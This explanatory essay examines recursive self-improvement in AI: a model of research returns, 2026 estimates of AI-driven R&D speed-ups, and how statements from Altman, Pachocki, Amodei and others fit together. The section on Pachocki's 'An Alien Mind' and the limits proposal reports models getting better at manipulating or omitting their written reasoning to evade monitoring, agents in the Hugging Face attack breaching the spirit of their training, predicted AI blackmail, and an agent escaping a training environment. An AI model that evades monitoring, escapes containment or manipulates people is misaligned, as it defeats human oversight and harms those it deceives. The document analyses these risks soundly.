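An AI company that discovers a better way to train models can use it on its next model right away, with very little further work. If AI systems make some of these discoveries, the next model arrives sooner or can do more, and that model then does more of the research on its successor. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If the loop became strong enough, progress would no longer follow the steady exponential that makes Altman's forecast plausible.

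Better software strengthens the loop in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models separately. A more efficient model lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and a more capable one can do tasks that previously only people could do. The second effect matters because, by Amdahl's law, research could never go more than ten times faster if people still had to do a tenth of it at their old speed.

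The loop also needs computing power, both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. The loop needs training data and time as well, since a large training run can take months and the new model can't help with research until it is usable. And adding researchers brings less than proportional gains, because many of them will try the same things.

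### A simple model of the loop

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R stand for all the research done so far. If each doubling of R yields r doublings of S, then, leaving out constants,

S = R^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research goes twice as fast when the software is twice as good. To double S, the AI researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But they now work twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

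2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

When r is 1, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and quality grows exponentially. The table shows what happens when r is above or below 1, assuming the first doubling takes twelve months.

| r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 1.35 times as long | 12, 16, 22, 29 | about 53 years |
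| 1 | unchanged | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | about 0.89 times as long | 12, 11, 10, 8 | about 6.3 years |

Small differences in r matter a great deal over ten doublings. With r = 1.2, the curve would reach infinity after about nine years, although real software would hit some limit first. This curve still accelerates more gently than a hyperbola on which each doubling takes half as long as the last, a pace that would require an infinitely large r in this model.

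The model leaves out the jump in research speed that might come when AI first takes over the research. An r below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration, but with such a jump, progress could still be dramatic for a year. If research became ten times faster overnight, the first doubling would take about five weeks. Even with r = 0.7, quality would double three times in the first five months, which would have taken three years at the old pace. The loop would then slow down, and ten doublings would still take more than five years.

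### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues use a published estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so reaching a given level of ability took a third as much computing power as the year before. Staff and experimental computing at the leading companies also roughly tripled each year. Software quality therefore doubled about once for each doubling of research effort, which makes r about 1.

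That value is very uncertain. The other estimates they list for algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole training process. If research effort tripled every year, r could be from 0.4 to 2.1. Companies have also begun to use far more computing power for AI agents. If research effort has therefore grown faster than threefold a year, a given rate of algorithmic progress implies a lower r.

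The research group Forethought published two papers on the question in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then simulated how far and how fast this feedback might drive progress, using values for the returns to research (r) from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They thought it would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one (about a 60 percent chance), but gave only about a 20 percent chance to compressing more than ten. Both papers rely heavily on the same historical estimates of the returns to research, so their agreement adds little evidence.

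All of these figures come from a period when people did nearly all the research. The loop runs as the simple model describes only if research effort also rises in step with software quality, and people and chips still supply much of that effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated how much a slightly better AI model has to raise research effort for the loop to sustain an acceleration on its own. With r at about 1, they found that effort has to rise by at least 15 percent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

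They then compared this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the company's best public models gained 16 points. In an April 2026 survey, its engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only 9 percent. With no new chips or staff, each doubling of software quality would then take about a third longer than the last.

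Fourfold is probably too high. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such effects hard to estimate. But an average over the whole period may hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the help per point has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out the loop crossing the threshold soon.

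### How much research AI does at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 progress report shows how quickly its researchers have handed work to AI agents. Before June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

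These numbers measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much it helps them. If an agent spends eight hours on a bug that a colleague would have fixed in one, the total still rises by eight hours. OpenAI also reported that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but it had more chips to run them on. It warned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as such figures.

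AI has clearly begun to help develop AI, but people are still involved in the work. Agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, on both short and long tasks. However, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

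### Algorithms and chips

How much AI researchers can speed up progress depends partly on where past progress came from. If it came mostly from bigger training runs, better algorithms would add little without more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power they needed.

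This makes a software loop more plausible, because AI researchers produce ideas. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A model can be cheap to train because its makers first ran thousands of expensive experiments. His account also doesn't separate improvements people found from those AI found, so it is better evidence of how much a strong loop could achieve than of how strong the loop is now.

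### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

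METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

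The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Labor is only one input to research, so a gain in productivity speeds up progress by less. But if the 1.4 figure is closer to the truth and AI again accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI alone would be making progress about 1.3 times as fast.

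All six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The six forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

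They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgment about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. They also kept only the futures generated by their existing model that had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027, or somewhat later if they also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to be only 1.2-fold.

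The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their evidence and METR's assessment influenced the forecasters more than anything else. Before the forecasters saw that assessment, the most aggressive version of their own model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent. The gap could mean that the loop is much stronger than they thought, or that the new estimate is too high. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

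If AI doubled the speed of research and then stopped getting better at research, progress would settle onto a steeper exponential rather than enter a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. A good test for such a loop would be a year in which a company's progress sped up even though it added almost no chips or staff. Nobody has seen such a year, because the leading companies have been adding both as quickly as they can.

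### Why the loop might stay slow

Computing power is the most serious obstacle. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace experimental computing with research labor, based on how the companies' mix of the two changed with relative prices. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a surge of AI researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed supply of chips. In their other model, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the most advanced systems, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

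The data on wages and computing are too thin to settle which model is right. A lot depends on whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large training runs. If they do, ten thousand AI researchers can test ideas using few chips. If ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one, most of those researchers will be waiting for chips. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same number of chips can run more and more of them. But companies have historically used those efficiency gains to do bigger runs. Some algorithms help only at a large scale, so a company that stopped adding chips might gain little from them.

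AI may also be much better at some kinds of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, for instance in making a program run faster. These gains can run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. And if training has two steps that cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost. The researchers expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that fade unless AI gets better at the remaining work too.

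METR (2026) noted in July that AI agents outperform people on research problems when both have small budgets but fall behind when the budgets are large. This suggests that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas, while people keep finding more. A company that replaced its researchers with such agents might progress quickly for a quarter and then stall.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI-driven research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and it attributed this to reasoning models. People can invent something like that without much help from AI, and it may give progress only a one-time boost.

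Money and politics could also slow the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. If the loop depends on chips, cancellations like these would slow it.

A slow loop seems entirely possible on this evidence, and Whitfill and Wu's second model predicts one. The evidence from 2026 makes it more likely that AI is speeding up research at least a little. But the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they don't justify confidence either that the loop will explode or that it will fizzle out.

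### What people outside the companies would notice

Even a strong loop could be hard to see at first. On the curve with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of twelve months, software quality doubles five times in the first four years, compared with four times on a steady curve. An observer with imperfect measurements could easily miss the difference. The first ten doublings take a little over six years, but the next ten take less than two.

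*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Kaplan published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so large gains there wouldn't appear on the curve. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing, among other things, how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, because outsiders currently can't tell.

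The economy might not give much warning either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at running a hospital or managing a building site. The pattern of 2026, when famous theorems were proved but most offices changed little, is at least consistent with this. Christiano's test, which is based on how fast world output doubles, would show no takeoff during such a period.

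Altman would then be half right. Change in daily life would still feel gradual, because hospitals and offices would be adopting models from a year or two earlier, but AI's abilities would jump inside a few companies. Slow adoption can hide the jump without making it smaller, and it gives people less warning from weaker systems.

The gradual pace could then end quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that let AI learn a new job from very little experience. Such an AI could take over much of the slow work of adoption. Employers could then start using several years of progress at about the same time. If capability had doubled ten times in the two years since an office last changed its tools, its staff would get AI about a thousand times as capable as what they had been using.

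## Whether OpenAI's calm and urgent statements fit together

OpenAI's leaders have also warned that AI might begin to improve itself faster than people can follow. Some of these warnings predate "The Gentle Singularity", and the strongest came in the autumn of 2026, within months of calm forecasts from the company.

### A goal that became a forecast

In 2023, Altman treated a gradual transition as a goal. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI would help bring this about by releasing steadily stronger systems, a strategy it calls iterative deployment.

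He did not expect the slow pace to last. An AGI that could speed up its own progress might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and even a transition that started slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". He thought AI companies would likely need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Even if they had solved the technical alignment problems, society might need the extra time to adapt.

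The Alignment Forum copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, explains why OpenAI still wanted to build AGI soon. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because starting early would leave fewer spare chips for a new AI system to use all at once. This argument for speed is weaker now that companies have built enormous data centers.

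Later in 2023, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems. The three did not yet know how to organize such a decision.

Altman sounded calmer in 2024. At Davos in January, he said AGI would change the world and people's jobs much less than most people thought. At the DealBook Summit in December, he said he expected little to change in the first few years after AGI, but that a great deal might change after that.

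His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* describes the same two stages. Life would "go on mostly the same in the short run", and people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024, but the long-term changes to society and the economy would be "huge". He also worried that the balance of power between capital and labor could "easily get messed up" and might need early intervention.

"The Gentle Singularity" followed in June, and OpenAI's post about daily life came in November. In the company's tenth-anniversary post that December, Altman called superintelligence almost certain within ten years. He expected the future to feel weird but daily life to change very little in some sense. Altman and OpenAI were now mainly predicting a gradual transition, which in 2023 they had mainly described as a goal.

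### From February to August 2026

OpenAI's tone changed every few months in 2026. The vibecodehq blog post *Sam Altman*, about an interview he gave on February 20, quotes him as saying that the world was not prepared and that he now expected a "faster takeoff than I originally thought".

In April, OpenAI published a policy blueprint for superintelligence. According to an article reposted on europe.pub, OpenAI warned in it that "people will be harmed" without proper safeguards and promised a "higher quality of life for all". The company said it would watch for extreme cases, such as AI systems evading human control.

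In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) wrote that society and technology evolve together "and that requires time". He expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AI companies to solve serious problems before going further. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* found the language much softer than in "The Gentle Singularity", as if the takeoff Altman had announced there the year before had not begun.

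Three months later, in an interview released days after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." But Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as predicting that superintelligence would be "hugely positive". According to a Chinese summary of the interview, 茄子's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), he thought the greatest danger was a small group controlling AI, and he said that trading freedom for safety had always been a net loss in the long run.

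In August another podcaster, David Senra, asked Altman about a prediction that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. Altman was not convinced, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He said the AI industry, himself included, had been too ambitious about timelines.

### "An Alien Mind"

The most detailed warning came on September 6 from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that AI could keep progressing at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the systems of the next few years would probably bring "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and increasingly drive their own development, and he was concerned that nobody was prepared.

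Part of Pachocki's concern is that developers can't be sure how a model will act in situations unlike its training. They can reward good behavior in the cases they test, but a smarter model will encounter cases that nobody thought to include. His example is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of what they had learned.

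Because OpenAI has no good theory of when training carries over to new situations, it relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It rewards models for their results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning. Training then gives a model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing that reasoning down.

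He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI. But he believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped companies would often slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards.

OpenAI is still working toward the recursive self-improvement that Pachocki warns about. He wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to automating AI research, including alignment research. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that OpenAI was not trying to steer away from recursive self-improvement. Pachocki says a company has to pursue it to stay at the frontier, although he doubts that greatly speeding up AI research is the right collective choice.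 The two views are consistent, but acting on the second would require a shared agreement.

### The proposal for limits

By early November, Altman was calling human control a fundamental condition for developing AI, in the words of webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). On November 18, he told the *New York Times* that he and Brockman agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea," but disagreed about the risks and safeguards. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he thought people could give up control on purpose or lose it by accident.

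On November 30, the two men and their company, OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposed two principles for all the leading companies. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive threshold (both quoted in Downes, 2026).

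Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

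A week later, the venture capital firm a16z released an interview in which Altman defended the idea. He described himself as a natural accelerationist who had come to a regrettable conclusion. He said he was not very confident that people would be fine if someone pressed the button for full recursive self-improvement. He also said that the strangest part of living through the singularity was how odd time had come to feel, and that he felt this more strongly than any other change in his life, according to 凤凰网's translation.

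### Fast AI and slow daily life

The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to read the urgent ones as being about what AI can do and the calm ones as being about how people live. Altman's 2026 interviews support this reading. In July he said the singularity had begun, and in August he doubted that most businesses were about to face an upheaval. Both can be true if AI improves quickly while the economy adopts it slowly.

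"An Alien Mind" is harder to fit into this division, because Pachocki's warnings are partly about everyday life. He expects that AI agents will be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and that some will trick or blackmail people. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers would affect its patients whether or not they had adopted AI. He also writes about a world in which AI could do most tasks.

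Altman's "Three Observations" also doesn't fit. He wrote there that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, so exponential growth in spending produces steady improvement. But he also wrote that the social and economic value of steady improvement is "super-exponential". For example, three equal steps in intelligence might multiply the value by 2, then by 8, then by 32. If so, AI would improve at a steady rate while its effects on the rest of the world grew explosively. Altman was explaining why investment would continue, and the value could be concentrated in a few industries at first, but people would notice if the economy grew like that for long.

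Timing may explain more of the difference, with the calm statements describing the first years and the urgent ones describing what comes later. In 2023, Altman expected a slow start and a quick finish, and in "Three Observations" he contrasted the short run with the long run almost in those words. Slow adoption would make the early years quiet, and recursive self-improvement could end the quiet period.

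However, "The Gentle Singularity" forecasts the 2030s as well as the next year or two, and the tenth-anniversary post also looked ten years ahead. Pachocki warns about the next few years. If his dates are right, the most dangerous part of the transition would fall in the period when Altman expected the things that matter most to stay the same. Timing can therefore reconcile the older statements with one another, but not "An Alien Mind" with "The Gentle Singularity".

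### How the singularity feels, and to whom

Altman could also mean that the change is very fast but doesn't feel fast. The July interview supports this reading. 茄子 reports that Altman described the singularity as a crazy exponential that keeps going and has no single tipping point. Without a tipping point, there may be no day when people feel that everything has changed. Altman also thought this was a decisive period in which the curve could go in very different directions.

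Altman's December remark about time is evidence against it, because the remark is about feeling. In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a second translation of the a16z interview, he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly well and people in 2020 could still roughly see 2025, but that he can't now say with confidence what will happen in 2029. By his account, the distance people can see ahead has shrunk from twenty years to five, and then to less than three, which comes close to the usual definition of a singularity. His claim that people in 2020 could roughly see 2025 also fits awkwardly with his 2025 argument that something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded extraordinary in 2020.

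Still, the forecast was about most people, and Altman runs an AI company. He felt the strangeness of time more than any other change, which might even mean that the rest of his life had changed fairly little. Other people may experience time this way later or not at all.

An earlier remark by Altman suggests that people will feel the change. According to IT Brief UK, he compared the mood inside OpenAI to the first weeks of the pandemic, when some researchers expected a major change before the public had taken it in. In early 2020, people outside the affected places were calm because the virus had not reached them yet, and their calm did not predict how they would feel in April. In the a16z interview, Altman also expected the public to feel scientific progress from week to week and month to month, which is hard to reconcile with daily life feeling constant.

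Perhaps OpenAI says different things to different audiences. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please, treats the 2025 essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Pachocki, by contrast, was writing partly for researchers and governments. The pandemic comparison could likewise be read as the private mood behind a calmer public message.

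But OpenAI often expresses hope and alarm to the same audience. *Built for broad benefit* calls the company optimistic about AI and, in the next sentence, "clear-eyed about the risks". Altman made his case for limits on the podcast of a venture capital firm whose co-founder, Ben Horowitz, calls himself an accelerationist too. If Altman only told audiences what they wanted to hear, he would have chosen a different subject. Differences in audience may explain some of the emphasis, but they can't explain most of the disagreement.

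### Whether Altman changed his mind

The evidence for a change of mind is strongest on policy. In July, Altman said that people who traded freedom for safety always lost in the long run, and by December he wanted companies to agree on how intelligent AI may become. The two positions are partly compatible, since he also wants limits that keep power out of the hands of a few. But he called the new position regrettable, as people usually do when they reach a conclusion they once resisted. In "Our principles" he had promised that OpenAI would update its positions as it learned more.

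Much of the new position was already in the 2023 essay. Altman thought then that the last stages would be quick, that companies might have to slow down together, and that the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit how fast the computing power for new models grows. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later moved from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly to seeing it as a continuous process, with a more practical approach to safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes that approach as learning from real use as well as theory. But Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in 2023.

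His views on speed have also moved in both directions. In February 2026 he expected a faster takeoff than he had before, and in August he expected a slower transition. The two statements are compatible if one is about AI and the other about the economy. He has been less careful with the word "singularity". In July he said people were in it, but in December he said, "We are on the eve of the singularity," according to 凤凰网, which quotes the sentence in English.

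Most of the statements fit together if Altman expects AI to improve very fast, daily life to lag behind it for some years, and the later stages to be dangerous. He has held roughly this view since 2023. By late 2026, OpenAI had changed its view of how soon the dangerous stages will come and how much companies and governments must do to keep them manageable. "The Gentle Singularity" fits worst, because Altman extended his calm predictions into the 2030s while describing the start of the loop that his chief scientist now fears.

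### What limits would do to the forecast

Altman has not withdrawn his prediction of a gradual transition. Asking for limits is compatible with that prediction if it assumes the limits will be followed, but Altman did not attach this condition to it in 2025.

He did attach a different condition, which was to solve alignment first. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer thought alignment would be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's argument that even if AI is perfectly aligned, something vastly beyond people's understanding "may also be beyond our control". So the proposal withdraws part of the 2025 position.

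The size of the change depends on how likely companies are to agree. Let M mean that the transition is manageable and L that effective limits are in place. Then

P(M) = P(M | L) × P(L) + P(M | no L) × (1 − P(L))

A forecast of a manageable transition is now partly a forecast about politics, because it depends on whether effective limits are adopted. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a manageable transition is 90 percent with limits and 40 percent without them. If effective limits are 80 percent likely, the overall chance is 80 percent. If they are only 20 percent likely, it falls to 50 percent. In December, Altman said OpenAI was discussing the details with other companies, and he was fairly optimistic about an agreement.

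An agreement would also need something to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on intelligence would mean a perplexity that no model could get below.

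The score is easy to compute, but no particular value marks the point where a model becomes as intelligent as a person, so companies would still have to decide how a given perplexity compares with human ability. Like Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss, perplexity also gives little information about later training. In the a16z interview, Altman described thousands of agents working together on one problem as a new dimension of scaling. A limit on each model's perplexity would not restrict how many copies a company runs.

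OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the company applied that standard strictly, the threshold could be close, because Pachocki had already reported in September that its main method of monitoring was getting less reliable. But the company could also apply it loosely, and keep raising the limit above its newest model so that it never stopped anyone. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a company that says it has paused its most capable models, but a voluntary pause by one company is much easier to end than a shared rule. Better evidence of a real limit would be an outside body stopping a company that had the chips and the method to train a stronger model.

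If the limits worked, the transition would be gradual for a different reason. In 2025, Altman expected a smooth curve because he thought technology progresses that way and people adapt. Under the 2026 proposal, developers would stop advancing AI at a threshold until they had shown that the next step was safe. He told a16z that the limit need not be permanent, since people might become more intelligent through better explanations, biological discoveries or brain-computer interfaces. The pace would then depend partly on how quickly people can improve, which is much closer to the gradual transition he wanted in 2023 than to the one he predicted in 2025.

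## How leaders of other AI companies differ

OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on November 30, 2026. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he had delayed the company's next model and asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei is known for warnings and Altman for optimism, but they expect many of the same events.

The table compares the views of Amodei and seven other prominent people in the industry on how fast AI will improve, how soon jobs and daily life will change, whether institutions can keep up, and what should happen next. The last two questions share a column because most of the eight answer both at once.

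| | How fast AI will improve | Jobs and daily life | Institutions and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI may soon be able to build its own successors | Large, lasting job losses are possible | Governments are too slow, so AI needs binding rules and a slower pace |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in two to three years | Perhaps ten times the Industrial Revolution, ten times as fast | A standards body should test models and could coordinate a slowdown |
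| Elon Musk, xAI | Smarter than any person by 2027 | Work becomes optional in 10 to 20 years | Governments should regulate AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Human level at most professional tasks by 2027 | AI takes over most office tasks | Superintelligence should stay limited and under human control |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Economic growth is the real measure | Change comes as businesses adopt AI | A person must answer for what AI does |
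| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence is in sight | People spend more time creating and connecting | Everyone should have a personal superintelligence |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Rapidly | Every job changes, but productive firms hire more | Companies should develop AI in the open |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | Gradually, and only with new methods | Economists know better than AI researchers | Governments should regulate products, not research |

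### Why Amodei expects slow benefits and fast risks

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei rejected two extreme forecasts. He thought a superhuman AI would not transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments would take longer than that however intelligent the AI was. He found it just as implausible that a lack of data and social obstacles would keep such an AI from adding much, since he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

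Amodei pictured powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expected slow experiments and approvals to limit these models at first, but he thought the models would get around many of the delays over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments. He therefore agreed with people who expect AI to spread slowly, but only about the early years.

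Amodei also doubted that people can adapt to any speed of change. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum post about his essay, quotes him as saying that the pace he described, in a scenario where everything goes right, was "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". Altman, writing the following year, thought people could adapt to almost anything.

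In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Altman also expected whole classes of jobs to go away, but he gave no number or date.

In January 2026, Amodei published another long warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it a must-read more for its remedies than its warnings. Like Altman, Amodei believed AI was improving smoothly. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes him describing "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the public's changing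 moods. Altman found this smoothness reassuring, but Amodei did not, and he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

Amodei expects slow adoption but is still alarmed, and he explained why most clearly in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He worried that slow institutions would hold back the benefits of AI while failing to restrain its risks. He compared governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In the several years that Congress may need to pass a law, he wrote, AI could go from an amusing toy to the country of geniuses. He also noted that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he feared that a large number of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the system.

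Attacks can spread much faster than cures, as the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 suggest, so slow institutions leave people less protected even as they keep daily life calmer. Altman thinks this slowness softens the transition, while Amodei considers it part of the danger. Amodei's argument is strongest for cyberattacks. It is weaker for biological weapons, which still require materials and laboratory work, and for job losses, which may come slowly for the same reasons that adoption does.

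Amodei wants to slow those job losses further. He favors wage insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would support long-term payments such as a universal basic income. Even with these measures, he sees a decent chance of lasting job losses, because AI can substitute for human thinking more broadly than earlier machines could.

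### Amodei's calls for a slower pace

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had come to favor slowing down. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he didn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so using them to study the dangers of powerful AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models had become an excellent source of evidence about what goes wrong.

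He argued for urgency, saying that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. METR's later assessment of Anthropic also supports a speedup, though its range of estimates included almost no change.

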